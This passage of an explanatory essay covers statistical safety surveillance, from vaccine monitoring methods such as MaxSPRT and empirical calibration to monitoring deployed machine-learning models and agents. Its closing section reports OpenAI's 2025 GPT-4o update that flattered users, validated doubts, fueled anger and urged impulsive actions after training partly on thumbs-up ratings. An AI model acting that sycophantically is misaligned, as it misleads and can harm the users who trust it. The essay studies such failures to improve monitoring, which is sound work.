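The same caution applies when there is no alert. In 2005, doctors reported several cases of Guillain–Barré syndrome after the meningococcal vaccine, and according to Davis, the network's lack of an alert helped vaccination continue. Yet after two years and 120,000 doses, the researchers expected only 0.18 cases if the vaccine did not raise the risk. They saw none, but they would have had a 41% chance of seeing none even if the vaccine had multiplied the risk by five.

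### When the records are late

A patient who falls ill today may not appear in the network's files for weeks, and some hospital claims take several months to arrive. If the analysts compare the cases they have so far with the full number they expect, a vaccine will look safer than it is.

The simplest way to handle delayed records is to wait for them. Nelson and colleagues left each person out of the Shingrix analysis until 12 weeks after vaccination, which allowed six weeks for the risk window and another six for the records to arrive. This requires no estimate of the delay, but nobody's illness can contribute to an alert until almost three months after vaccination. *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance* (Gandhi, Iannacone and colleagues, 2025), a review of 18 vaccine studies, notes that researchers found such a wait unacceptable during the COVID-19 pandemic, when millions of people were getting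 new vaccines every week.

The alternative is to reduce the expected number to match the records that should have arrived. Jeong, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea*, calculated the expected cases at the end of month s as

sum over months t of (person-days at risk in month t) × (baseline rate per day) × P(s, t)

where P(s, t) is the share of cases from month t that normally reach the database by the end of month s.

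Suppose the baseline rate predicts 10 cases a month, and that 40% of records arrive by the end of the same month, 80% by the end of the next and 95% by the end of the one after. After three months, 30 cases should have occurred, but only 4 + 8 + 9.5 = 21.5 should be in the database. If the vaccine doubles the risk, the database will contain 43. Comparing 43 cases with an expected 30 gives a MaxSPRT statistic of 2.5, below the typical alert threshold of 3 to 4. Comparing them with the correct 21.5 gives 8.3. This correction removes the bias from late records, but the statistic is still lower than the 11.6 that complete records would give (60 cases against 30), because some of the evidence hasn't arrived.

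The correction depends on the delays staying the same. If records start arriving faster than P(s, t) implies, the analysts will expect too few cases and may raise a false alarm. This could have happened in Korea, where insurance claims came in faster during the early pandemic than before it, so Jeong and colleagues used the faster pattern.

They tested the method by replaying the records of more than 43 million vaccinated people, month by month, as the data had accumulated. The method raised no alert for their negative control, colonic diverticulitis, an inflammation of the bowel. Its first alert for myocarditis was dated September 2021, more than five months before the Korean authorities accepted a link with the vaccines. Reports from abroad, though, may already have made Korean doctors more likely to diagnose myocarditis. A single negative control is also a weak check on false alarms, and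 the researchers did not adjust for testing many combinations of age group, vaccine type and dose.

### When the records change

Late records don't change earlier ones, but sometimes a record already used in a test turns out to be wrong, for example when a doctor revises a diagnosis or an auditor rejects an insurance claim. Sequential tests assume that old data stay fixed while new data accumulate, an assumption that Silva and Maro call *anchoring*.

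In their example, four cases out of four in the risk window had a probability of 0.012 if the vaccine was harmless, so the researchers raised an alert. Suppose they later discover that one patient fell ill after the risk window had closed. The result is now three out of four, with a probability of 0.11, which is over four times the limit the plan set for the first look and more than double the 0.05 it set for the whole of surveillance. The spending plan has no rule for withdrawing an alert that has already gone out.

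Some teams avoid the problem by freezing the data as they stood at each look, even if they later learn the data were wrong. Others start a new spending plan as though they had never tested before, which allows more false alarms than they intended. Silva and Maro instead build a margin for error into the thresholds. Before surveillance begins, the analysts state the largest net number of cases they think could wrongly appear in the risk window. The software then sets thresholds high enough that the chance of a false alarm stays within the plan at every look, even if that many cases are misplaced. It also extends the maximum length of surveillance to keep the intended chance of detecting a real harm.

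When misplaced cases are the only kind of error, this amounts to adding the margin to each threshold. In the small example, a margin of one would raise the threshold at the first look from four to five, making an alert impossible because there are only four cases. In a larger simulated example, a margin of two raised the threshold after 10 cases from 10 to 12, which also rules out an alert at that look, and the threshold after 20 cases from 16 to 18.

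Silva and Maro tested the approach on simulated data in which half the cases would fall in the exposed group by chance. The table gives their results for up to three misplaced cases. The last column shows the average number of cases, across both groups, before an alert for a doubled risk when none of the errors the margin allows for occur.

| Misplaced cases | False alarms, ordinary plan | False alarms, plan with a matching margin | Cases needed to detect a doubled risk |
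|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.1% | 5.1% | 53 |
| 1 | 6.8% | 4.9% | 60 |
| 2 | 14.4% | 4.1% | 70 |
| 3 | 18.2% | 4.1% | 78 |

Two wrong records out of more than a hundred nearly triple the rate of false alarms. Guarding against them requires 17 more cases, about a third more than the ordinary plan needs. Analysts need fewer extra cases when they compare one group with a historical rate, as in the Poisson version of MaxSPRT. There, each misplaced case they allow for adds between two and three cases to the number they must wait for.

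The delay matters when the harm is real. Silva and Maro applied both plans to records from nine sites on a side effect that researchers had already established. At the first look, 16 of 20 cases were in the treated group, which met the ordinary threshold of 16 and triggered an alert. A margin of one raised the threshold to 17, so the analysts would have had to wait for the next look. When they extracted the same period's records again months later, one case had disappeared, but it was from the comparison group, so the correction strengthened the evidence of harm.

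A team can choose its margin by extracting the same period's records several times and counting how many change. If a service's records are fairly stable, a margin of one or two is probably worth the delay. A team that expects many more errors would do better to improve the records first.

### Historical and concurrent comparison groups

All of these methods assume that the expected number of cases is correct. That number usually comes from *historical* rates, which measure how often the illness occurred in the same database in earlier years. Gandhi and colleagues found that 78% of the studies they reviewed used historical rates and 44% used a *concurrent* group, people whom the researchers followed over the same period as the vaccine recipients. Some studies used both.

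Historical rates are estimated from a lot of data, so comparisons with them can detect rare harms quickly. In the meningococcal study, two early cases of low platelets would have triggered an alert. For facial paralysis, the researchers also compared the vaccinated group with a concurrent control group of the same size. Because there were so few cases in either group, an alert would have required five cases among the vaccinated and none among the controls.

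Historical rates are a weak comparison because illnesses and record-keeping change over time, as the network discovered in its early work on whooping-cough vaccines. A concurrent comparison group avoids that problem, but people who choose to be vaccinated may be healthier, or more willing to see a doctor, than people who don't. At the end of the Shingrix study, Nelson and colleagues compared vaccinated people with others who had come in for a routine check-up over the same two years. The vaccinated group had 47% less anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction. A vaccine is very unlikely to prevent allergic reactions, so the two groups or their records must have differed in some other way. They also found that Shingrix recipients had 32% more anaphylaxis than past recipients of Zostavax, although that difference could have been due to chance.

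Analysts can adjust only for differences that appear in the records. Nelson and colleagues calculated separate historical rates by age, sex and health plan. *Maximized sequential probability ratio test regression* (Silva, Montalban and de Oliveira, 2025) extended MaxSPRT to account for characteristics such as age and sex.

### Why more data makes bias worse

Bias does not average out as cases accumulate, the way chance errors do, so even a slight bias will trigger a false alarm in a very large database. Suppose that vaccinated people receive 20% more diagnoses of some illness for reasons unrelated to the vaccine. If 10 cases are expected, the bias adds two and the MaxSPRT statistic is about 0.2, too low to trigger an alarm. If 1,000 cases are expected, the bias adds 200 and the statistic is about 19, which makes a false alarm practically certain.

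Researchers can measure how often a comparison with historical rates gives a false signal by running it on negative controls, which are outcomes that no vaccine should cause. *Bias, Precision and Timeliness of Historical (Background) Rate Comparison Methods* (Li, Lai and colleagues, 2021) compared how often 93 negative controls occurred after vaccination and in the previous year, for four groups of vaccines in four large American databases. If chance had been the only source of error, about 5% of the negative controls would have shown a significant difference. Between 20% and 100% did, depending on the vaccine, the database and the type of adjustment.

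Even after adjustment for age and sex, at least 40% of the negative controls produced false alarms in 12 of 13 analyses. The researchers also tried counting the historical cases from the date of a random visit to a doctor. This was meant to make the comparison fairer, since everyone who gets a vaccine has just had contact with the health system, and people in contact with it tend to get more diagnoses. For the 2009 swine flu vaccine, this reduced false alarms from 100% to 50% in one database but increased them from 50% to 80% in another. Using both adjustments together generally worked better but still left far too many false alarms.

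Historical comparisons did detect most increases in risk. Li and colleagues created artificial harms by adding cases to the negative controls, multiplying the risk by 1.5, 2 or 4, and the analyses missed no more than 20% of them. This low miss rate is weak evidence that the method works well, because a method that raises an alert for nearly everything will seldom miss a harm.

### Empirical calibration

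If bias is unavoidable, one can at least measure it and demand stronger evidence. This is the idea of *empirical calibration*, which Schuemie, Bu and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance*, combined with MaxSPRT. It works as follows:

1. Choose 50 to 100 negative controls. For the swine flu vaccine, the 93 outcomes included bruised toes and hepatitis C.
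2. Run exactly the same analysis on each of them as on the suspected harm, and record the logarithm of the estimated rate ratio. Without bias or chance, every one of these would be zero.
3. Work out how much of the spread among the estimates is more than chance would produce. Schuemie and colleagues describe this remaining error with a normal distribution that has mean m and standard deviation σ.
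4. Judge the suspected harm against that distribution instead of against zero. If y is the logarithm of its estimated ratio and s is its standard error, the calibrated one-sided p-value is

1 − Φ((y − m) / √(σ² + s²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

Suppose the negative controls have a typical ratio of 1.2, so m = 0.18, and σ is 0.2. The suspected harm has an estimated ratio of 1.5, so y = 0.41, with a standard error of 0.15. If we ignore bias, the p-value is 0.003, which looks like strong evidence. The calibrated p-value is 0.19, because an outcome that the vaccine didn't cause could quite easily have had a ratio of 1.5 in this database.

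To account for repeated testing, the analysts calibrate the MaxSPRT threshold by simulating thousands of harmless vaccines. For each one, they draw a random bias from the fitted distribution, multiply the expected number of cases by it, generate counts for every look, and record the highest value the statistic reaches. They set the threshold at the level that only 5% of the simulated vaccines exceed. At each new look, they re-estimate the bias from the latest data on the negative controls.

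Schuemie and colleagues tried every combination of the two corrections on nine months of swine flu vaccinations. When they used historical rates for comparison and applied neither correction, 28.0% of the negative controls raised a false alarm. MaxSPRT alone reduced this to 18.3%, calibration alone to 10.8%, and both together to 5.4%, close to the intended 5%. Bias therefore caused more false alarms than repeated testing, which had received most of the statisticians' attention.

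They also tried a *self-controlled* design, which compares the 28 days after a person's vaccination with other periods in the same person's life. Without any correction, it produced false alarms for only 4.3% of the negative controls, so there was little for calibration to correct. A better comparison is preferable to a correction, but the researchers would not have known this design was better without the negative controls.

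The loss of sensitivity follows from the formula, because more data shrinks s but not σ. In the example above, even unlimited data would not make an estimated ratio below 1.67 statistically significant. If a vaccine raised the risk by half, the typical bias would push the estimate up to about 1.8. But because the bias varies between outcomes, the analysis would still miss the harm about 35% of the time, however many people it affected. Li and colleagues found that calibration reduced false alarms to about the intended level but made the analyses miss more of the artificial harms in every scenario. Schuemie and colleagues could not measure this loss on their real data because they had only negative controls.

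Calibration also assumes that the suspected harm is subject to the same kinds of bias as the negative controls, which Schuemie and colleagues admit is "a leap of faith". This is probably reasonable for bias from who gets vaccinated, but it fails for bias from publicity. If news reports lead doctors to look for one illness in vaccinated people, diagnoses of that illness will rise while diagnoses of bruised toes do not, and the calibrated test will still raise a false alarm.

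### Short windows and continuing use

Rapid cycle analysis depends heavily on the short risk window. Lieu and colleagues used a baseline rate for Guillain–Barré syndrome of 1.4 cases per 100,000 people a year, which predicts 0.16 cases in the 42 days after 100,000 vaccinations. If the vaccine caused three more, the researchers would almost certainly notice, since chance would produce three or more cases only about once in 1,600 such groups. If the vaccine caused the same three cases at unpredictable times over five years, they would be much harder to detect, because the baseline rate predicts seven cases over that period and chance would produce ten or more 17% of the time.

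A vaccination also has a definite date, which health plans usually record. Most recipients are healthy, and a popular vaccine reaches many people within months. Gandhi and colleagues give these as the main reasons researchers have used the method for vaccines and not for slow harms such as cancer or kidney damage. Their review found no uses for other medicines, but this is weak evidence because they searched for vaccine studies. MaxSPRT did detect drug side effects in the replay of old insurance claims, but it took more than a year to do so.

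Drugs that people take continuously are harder to monitor. A patient may skip doses, stop for a month or take the drug for an unapproved purpose, so the records give only a rough idea of exposure. The illness being treated may also cause the outcome under study. Rofecoxib presented both problems. The self-controlled design, which worked well for the swine flu vaccine, needs periods when the person was not exposed, and a patient who takes a pill every day for years has none after starting treatment.

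Regular use of a chatbot is more like taking a daily pill than getting a vaccination. The company has an exact record of every conversation, which is better exposure data than any health plan has for pills. But someone who uses the product every day never leaves the risk window, and a harm such as growing dependence has no clear date of onset. The method would work better for a sudden harm from a new version of the model, particularly if the company released that version to different users on different dates. Researchers could compare the two weeks before each user's first day with the new version to the two weeks after. They would still need to know what happened to those users. Health plans learn this from diagnoses, which AI companies do not normally have.

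## 2022 to 2026: Monitoring machine-learning models when outcomes arrive late or never

A hospital may use a machine-learning model to predict which patients will return within a month, and a bank may use one to predict who will repay a loan. They usually find out eventually whether a prediction was right, but the correct answer, which researchers call a *label*, can take weeks or years to arrive. Sometimes it never arrives, as when a bank turns away an applicant and so never learns whether that person would have repaid.

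In the past few years, statisticians have developed methods for monitoring such models under much weaker assumptions than Wald's, most of them based on an imaginary bet. Statisticians using these methods don't have to know how the errors are distributed, or fix an end date in advance as they do with MaxSPRT.

### A bet that cannot pay while the model is safe

Suppose a hospital will accept a model that is wrong about at most 10% of patients. An analyst starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and, before learning each patient's outcome, bets that the model's prediction will turn out wrong. An error doubles the stake, and a correct prediction costs the analyst a ninth of it. If the model is wrong exactly 10% of the time, the stake changes on average by a factor of

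0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 8/9 = 1

so the analyst has no advantage. If the model does better than that, the stake shrinks on average. With 4 errors among the first 40 patients, the stake would be 0.23. With 10 errors, it would be 30.

*Ville's inequality*, which Jean Ville published in 1939, turns this bet into a test. If a stake starts at 1 and cannot grow on average, the probability that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α. To see why, suppose the stake had a 6% chance of reaching 20. An analyst who stopped betting at that point would finish with at least 0.06 × 20 = 1.2 on average, but a stake that cannot grow on average must finish with at most 1. So if the hospital raises an alert when the stake reaches 20, it has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm, whether it checks after every patient or once a year. Statisticians call a test with this guarantee *anytime-valid*.

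The size of the stake is an *e-value*, a quantity that is never negative and averages at most 1 if the hypothesis under test is true. A larger e-value is stronger evidence against the hypothesis. Here it equals Wald's likelihood ratio for an error rate of 20% against one of 10%. If the true rate is 20%, the e-value reaches 20 after about 67 patients. Betting also works when the analyst can't write down a likelihood, because it requires only a limit on the average error. Errors can have any size between 0 and 1, and the risk can vary from patient to patient as long as it stays within the limit.

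An analyst can also estimate the error rate by placing a separate bet against every possible rate and ruling out each rate once the bet against it reaches 20. The remaining rates form a *confidence sequence*, a range that the analyst updates as data arrive. There is at least a 95% chance that the range contains the true rate the whole time, through every update. An ordinary 95% confidence interval has that chance only at a single sample size chosen in advance.

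### Restarting the bet

A single bet has the same weakness as Wald's test without its lower boundary. After 1,000 patients at an error rate of 10%, the stake is typically so small that, if the error rate then doubled, it would take more than 800 further patients just to bring it back to 1.

Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo solved this in *E-detectors* (2022) by starting a new bet with every observation and combining all the bets into an *e-detector*. Adding up the stakes gives the Shiryaev–Roberts formula with a betting factor (2 or 8/9 in the example) in place of the likelihood ratio, and taking the largest stake gives a version of CUSUM.

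As with the original Shiryaev–Roberts statistic, the threshold sets the average run length. If the hospital raises an alert when the sum of the stakes reaches 1,000, the first false alarm comes after at least 1,000 patients on average. According to *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022), e-detectors were the first methods with a provable average run length for many problems where the data's distribution is unknown.

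Shin and colleagues demonstrated the method on the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team that was losing badly in 2010–11. They assumed only that no game would end with a margin above 80 points and that the team's average margin was at most −1 before any improvement. They looked for a rise in the average margin to above +1, with an average run length of at least 1,000 games, or more than ten regular seasons. The method raised an alert during the 2014–15 season, after the star LeBron James had returned.

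An analyst who wants to limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm can instead divide one stake of 1 among all possible start dates. Later start dates get smaller shares, so the detection delay grows with the logarithm of the time before the change. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) also notes that this stricter guarantee often lengthens the delay. For a model that will be used for years, targeting an average run length is usually more practical.

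### Alerts only for harmful changes

The data that a model receives change all the time, and many changes do no harm. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, argued that a monitor should ignore a change unless the error rate rises by more than a tolerance chosen in advance. Their method, which they presented at a conference in 2022, became the starting point for most of the work that followed:

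1. Measure the error rate on labeled data from before deployment, and calculate an upper confidence limit U.
2. As labels arrive after deployment, calculate L_t, the lower limit of a confidence sequence for the average error rate since launch.
3. Raise an alert when L_t > U + ε, where ε is the tolerance.

A false alarm can occur only if at least one of the two limits is wrong, so its probability is at most the sum of the limits' error probabilities. This holds even if the error rate drifts. If labels arrive in batches weeks after the predictions, alerts come later, but false alarms do not become more likely as long as the delay is unrelated to the outcome.

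In one test, the researchers gave distorted handwritten digits, in batches of 50, to an image classifier trained on clean ones. With a tolerance of 10%, only one distortion consistently caused an alert. It shifted the digit within the image, which to a person arguably looks like the least harmful change. In photographs with three levels of artificial fog, only the thickest was consistently harmful. A monitor that reacted to any change in the images would also have raised alerts for the harmless distortions.

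The two confidence limits make the test cautious. In one of the researchers' simulations, U was about 2.5 percentage points above the measured error rate with 1,000 labeled examples. If the measured rate were 10% and the tolerance 5 points, L_t would have to exceed 17.5% to cause an alert. A rise to 16% would almost never do so, even though the 6-point increase exceeds the tolerance.

Averaging over the whole period since launch causes a longer delay. Suppose a model is wrong about 10% of the time for its first 1,000 cases, and about 30% of the time after that. The average since launch takes another 600 cases to reach 17.5%, and L_t takes even longer. If the error rate had risen after 10,000 cases instead, the average would take another 6,000. Podkopaev and Ramdas point out that starting a new test with every case, as Lorden did, gives a change detector with a known average run length. *Sequential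 change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) applied another change detector to the same problem and showed that its expected delay is shorter when the error rate rises more.

### When bad outcomes arrive last

Delays do more damage when their length depends on the outcome. Suppose a lender uses a model to approve small loans. Good borrowers often repay within weeks, but the lender records a default only after months of missed payments. After two months, the lender has recorded 90% of the eventual repayments but only 30% of the eventual defaults.

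Normally 10% of borrowers default, but this time 200 of 1,000 will default because the model has got worse. After two months, the lender has recorded 720 repayments and 60 defaults, an apparent default rate of 7.7%. That is below the usual 10%, even though the true rate has doubled. More loans would only make the lender more confident in the wrong figure. The limit on false alarms still holds, but it does not limit the chance of missing the rise.

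The lender could wait until every outcome is due, as the researchers who monitored Shingrix did, or compare the new loans with older loans at the same age. Two months after making 1,000 ordinary loans, it would have recorded 810 repayments and 30 defaults, an apparent default rate of 3.6%. Against that baseline, 7.7% is alarming. As with late medical records, this comparison works only while the delays stay the same.

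The bias can also be in the opposite direction. A hospital knows about a readmission the same day, but it has to wait 30 days to confirm that a patient has not been readmitted. Ten days after it starts using a model, every confirmed outcome for the new patients is a readmission.

### Estimating the missing labels

When labels arrive too late or never, a monitor needs a proxy for them. In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) trained a second model, an *error estimator*, to predict from each case's inputs how wrong the monitored model would be. Predicting the error can be easier than the original task, because the estimator may only need to learn which groups of cases the monitored model handles badly.

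The estimators typically explained less than 30% of the variation in errors, so the researchers used them only to sort cases into probable large errors and probable small ones. On labeled data, they chose a cut-off that caught as many large errors as possible while keeping false flags below 20% of all flags. After deployment, their monitor tracks the share of cases flagged, subtracts the share of false flags found in the labeled data, and applies a test like Podkopaev and Ramdas's to the result.

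The researchers tested the method on more than 7,000 artificial shifts in four datasets on subjects such as house prices and credit. It detected 83% of the harmful shifts, and 11% of its alerts were false. Simply averaging the estimated errors detected 67%, and 41% of its alerts were false. These figures may overstate how well the method works, because the researchers counted a shift as harmful if the same kind of test would have raised an alert with the true labels.

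In a tougher test using US census data, the researchers trained a model for each state on 2014 data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000, then applied it to other states and years. The monitor detected 48% of the harmful shifts, on average about 430 cases after the shift began, and only 2% of its alerts were false. Averaging the estimated errors instead detected 1% of the harmful shifts.

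Its limit on false alarms depends on false flags not becoming more common after deployment. That condition held in only about half of the shifts Amoukou and colleagues examined. When it failed, the rate of false flags usually rose by less than one percentage point, so the failure would seldom matter much.

A more serious failure occurs when the estimator is wrong about the same new cases as the model. Suppose a model makes 100 large errors in 1,000 cases, and the estimator flags 100 cases, 80 of them correctly. Then a fifth of the cases start coming from a group that is new to both the model and the estimator. The model makes large errors on 60% of these cases, but the estimator flags none.

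| Per 1,000 cases | Large errors | Cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 100 | 100 |
| After: 800 familiar cases | 80 | 80 |
| After: 200 unfamiliar cases | 120 | 0 |
| After: total | 200 | 80 |

Large errors have doubled, but flags have fallen by a fifth, so the test never raises an alarm, however long it runs. This happens even though the assumption about false flags holds, since their number has fallen from 20 to 16. The published experiments may understate this risk. In one, the model did badly on photographs of blond men, but the estimator's training data came from the same collection and so probably included such photographs.

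An estimator that uses only the inputs cannot detect a change that does not affect them. If a new strain of bacteria makes the same symptoms more dangerous, the patients' records look the same as before, so the estimated errors do not change.

### Adding a few true labels

A small number of true labels can correct a bad proxy. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, let a second model label most of the cases, and use a few true labels to measure how far off it is:

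estimated error rate = proxy's rate on unlabeled cases + (true rate − proxy's rate) on labeled cases

In the example above, the proxy's rate after the change is 8% and the true rate is 20%. A random sample of labeled cases would show a gap of about 12 points, and adding this to 8% gives the correct figure. The method also uses past data to set the proxy's weight, so a useless proxy does little harm.

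Zhang and colleagues tested the method on a classifier whose input images became noisier over time, with one labeled case and 15 unlabeled ones at each step. The classifier's error rate passed the permitted level at step 600. The new method raised an alert at about step 760. Podkopaev and Ramdas's method, which used only the labeled cases, raised one at about step 800, and a monitor that used no labels never did.

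They also monitored a small language model that began to receive questions it could not answer. Its error rate passed the limit at step 280, and the alerts came at about steps 500 and 530. The choice of proxy mattered more than the gap between these alerts suggests. The alert came at step 450 when GPT-4.1 supplied the missing labels, and at step 509 with the weakest of the five models they tried.

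These savings are useful but modest, and the researchers generally allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, which is more than most companies would want. The labeled cases must also be a random sample of current use. A company that took its true labels from user complaints would be correcting the proxy with biased data.

Proxies can also give warnings during a single task. An AI agent may take dozens of steps before anyone knows whether it has succeeded, so developers often have another model score each step. In *E-valuator*, Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026) turned such scores into a bet that the run will fail. Because they had to estimate the betting factors, Ville's inequality did not apply directly, so they set the alert threshold from earlier successful runs. A developer needs at least 59 such runs to be 95% confident of mistakenly stopping no more than 5% of successful runs. This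 guarantee holds only if new runs resemble the earlier ones. On one dataset, stopping the flagged runs preserved up to 90% of the agent's accuracy with 80% of the tokens.

### WATCH: adapting to some changes and diagnosing others

When a monitor raises an alert, engineers need to know what has changed. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) presents a monitor designed to help them find out. It first ranks the model's error on each new case among its errors on earlier cases. If nothing has changed, the new error is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking. The monitor keeps a running score of the evidence for a change, which grows if new errors cluster at one end.

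This bet alone would also win after a harmless change, or even an improvement, so WATCH runs a second test on the inputs alone. When that test detects a change, WATCH starts reweighting the earlier cases to match the new population. For example, if young patients have become twice as common, earlier young patients count twice as much. The main test then checks whether the new errors are still surprising after the reweighting.

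The authors illustrate the possible results with a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection:

- If the hospital starts treating more young adults, who were already common in the training data, only the input test reacts. WATCH adapts and raises no alert.
- If many patients are much older than those in the training data, both tests react, because reweighting cannot make up for missing examples.
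- If a new microbe makes children unusually ill, only the main test reacts. This points to a change in the relationship between the inputs and the outcome.

On a medical-spending dataset, an ordinary betting test raised unnecessary alerts after a harmless change in the population, but WATCH did not. The table gives the average number of cases between a harmful change and the alert, over 200 runs. The first pair of columns shows results with the chance of ever raising a false alarm limited to 1%, and the second pair shows results with the average run length set at 20,000 cases.

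| Dataset | WATCH, 1% limit | Podkopaev and Ramdas, 1% limit | WATCH, run length 20,000 | Podkopaev and Ramdas, run length 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bicycle rentals | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

WATCH is three to five times as fast as the older method under the stricter guarantee. When both methods are used as change detectors, WATCH is clearly faster on only one dataset, so much of the original gap probably arose because the older method has difficulty recovering from a long safe period. WATCH still needs far less computation than the faster version of the older method.

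Prinster and colleagues later found that an important theorem in their paper was wrong as stated. They added the condition that a new case may depend on which cases came before it, but not on their order. This condition holds for the changes WATCH tests for, so the experimental results remain valid.

WATCH's main test needs true labels, so it cannot help when outcomes never arrive. WATCH can also adapt to a change that harms people. Suppose a model is wrong about 30% of older patients and 5% of younger ones, and the share of older patients rises from 10% to 50%. The overall error rate rises from 7.5% to 17.5%. WATCH should raise no alert, because this rise is what the earlier data would predict for the new mix of patients. A test for a rise of more than 5 percentage points in the overall error rate would raise one, given enough labels. A hospital would do well to run both.

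### Predictions that change the outcome

Some labels arrive on time but no longer measure what the model predicted. If a hospital's model predicts that a patient is likely to be readmitted, a doctor may book a follow-up appointment. If that keeps the patient well, the prediction will look wrong. Researchers call this effect of predictions on outcomes *performativity*.

Suppose a model marks 100 patients as high-risk, and 40 of them would return to the hospital without extra care. If all 100 get an appointment and this prevents half the readmissions, only 20 return. The share of correct warnings falls from 40% to 20%, although the model has not changed.

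Treatment can also hide a real decline in a model's performance. Suppose a model labels 1,000 patients low-risk, and 5% of them would return without an appointment. As the model gets worse, this rises to 10%, or 100 patients. Doctors notice the 100 sickest patients and book appointments for them, including 60 of the 100 who would have returned. Among the 900 patients without an appointment, 40 return, or 4.4%. An analyst who checked only those 900 would think the model had improved.

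*Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2024) compares six ways to monitor such a model. They pair each of three criteria with each of two sources of data: ordinary records, where doctors choose who gets an appointment, and a trial that assigns appointments partly at random. All six use versions of CUSUM.

| What the monitor checks | What it needs | Main drawback |
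|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy of high-risk and low-risk predictions | Each patient's chance of getting an appointment | Slow if only a small group is affected |
| The same accuracy within chosen groups | The same, plus a threshold for each group | Weak if the analysts choose the wrong groups |
| Whether predicted risks are too extreme | A tolerance and a choice of groups | Hard to interpret, and sensitive to flaws the model always had |

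The first two criteria correct for treatment by weighting. If patients of a certain kind had a 20% chance of going without an appointment, each one who went without counts as five. With ordinary records, the hospital must first estimate these chances by studying how doctors respond to the model. The correction fails if doctors always follow the model, because some kinds of patient then never go without an appointment. A more accurate model makes this more likely. The third criterion avoids weighting by comparing each patient's outcome with the risk the model predicted for the treatment they received.

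In 12 simulated scenarios, the model got worse after 500 patients, and each monitor had at most a 10% chance of a false alarm over 4,000 patients. A simple monitor that ignored treatment was the fastest to detect a decline that affected everyone, but only because the share of correct warnings had already fallen when doctors began using the model. In other scenarios it was among the slowest. Of the six designs that accounted for treatment, those that checked for extreme predictions were consistently the most likely to detect the decline.

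Random assignment put more patients in the group with appointments, which helped detect declines in the model's predictions for that group but slowed detection of declines for patients without appointments. Feng and colleagues therefore consider it reasonable to check for extreme predictions in ordinary records. This avoids both a trial and a preliminary study, but the records must include everything that influenced both the doctor's decision and the patient's outcome. Doctors often act on things they never write down, and simulations cannot show how much this would matter in a real hospital.

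### Should hospitals have to use these tests?

In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that formal tests should replace the occasional manual checks that are common now. They cite a review that found post-release monitoring plans for only 9% of the AI health-care tools registered with the FDA. Clinicians who occasionally check average accuracy may notice a decline only after it has harmed patients, and an average can hide a decline in one group. Regulators could verify and reproduce a test with stated error rates.

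They propose testing first for a change in the data. If the test finds one, the hospital would test whether performance has fallen by more than a clinically meaningful amount, then identify the affected patients and collect more labels from them. This saves labels, but if the first test misses a change, the hospital never runs the second. Podkopaev and Ramdas's experiments also suggest that many of the changes the first test detects will be harmless.

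Most of the tests Dolin and colleagues list are also designed for a single comparison, so using them repeatedly would cause extra false alarms, as repeated testing does in clinical trials. Podkopaev and Ramdas found that dividing the permitted error rate among the checks fixed the problem but made the confidence limits much looser than those from betting-based methods. Dolin and colleagues mention anytime-valid methods, which would be a better default for a hospital that checks every month.

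The hardest objection to answer is the shortage of labels, which the authors acknowledge. Even an ordinary one-time test needs about 250 labeled cases to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from 10% to 15%. A hospital that confirms 20 outcomes a month would need about a year to collect them. "Statistically valid" usually means that a test limits false alarms, so a valid test can still be too slow to protect patients. A rule that required such tests should therefore also require hospitals to report how large a decline in performance they could detect, and how soon.

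That would still be better than occasional manual checks, whose false-alarm rate and delay nobody knows. But the proposal covers only models that make predictions, such as diagnoses and risk scores. The authors leave out language models because monitoring is unsolved even for these simpler systems. Harm that follows a conversation with a chatbot often has no clear definition or deadline, unlike a readmission, which is clearly defined and must occur within 30 days.

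## 2025 to 2026: What AI developers' own data caught, and how late

Companies that run chatbots have mostly described simpler tools than e-detectors: test questions, user ratings, complaints and software that searches conversation logs. Outsiders can rarely judge how well these work, because companies seldom publish what their monitoring missed. But OpenAI and Anthropic have described a few episodes in enough detail to date both the start of the problem and the company's response.

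### Three days to catch a flattering update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The new version was *sycophantic*: it told users what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it validated people's doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. On the night of Sunday 27 April, the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. At the time, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

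Three days is fast, but OpenAI also had a chance to catch the problem before release. It had run the update through sets of test questions and safety checks, and had asked expert testers to try it. It had also run an *A/B test*, which gives a small group of users the new version and compares them with users who still have the old one. Results on the test questions were generally good, though none of the checks required for release measured sycophancy. The A/B test suggested that users liked the update, but some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI relied on the test-question and A/B results and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

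A drug-safety reviewer might have decided differently, since a single good report can justify an investigation without a statistical alert. But the testers' unease was vague, and a company that held back every update over a vague complaint would release very few. OpenAI has since promised to let such concerns block a release even when the metrics look good. This policy could also block harmless updates, and the company could learn how often testers object to those only by keeping a record of their objections.

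### Why the ratings looked good

An A/B test avoids a problem the vaccine researchers faced, because its two groups use the product at the same time and differ only by chance. This test failed because of the outcomes OpenAI chose to compare, which were thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, stated preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use. OpenAI had also trained the update partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

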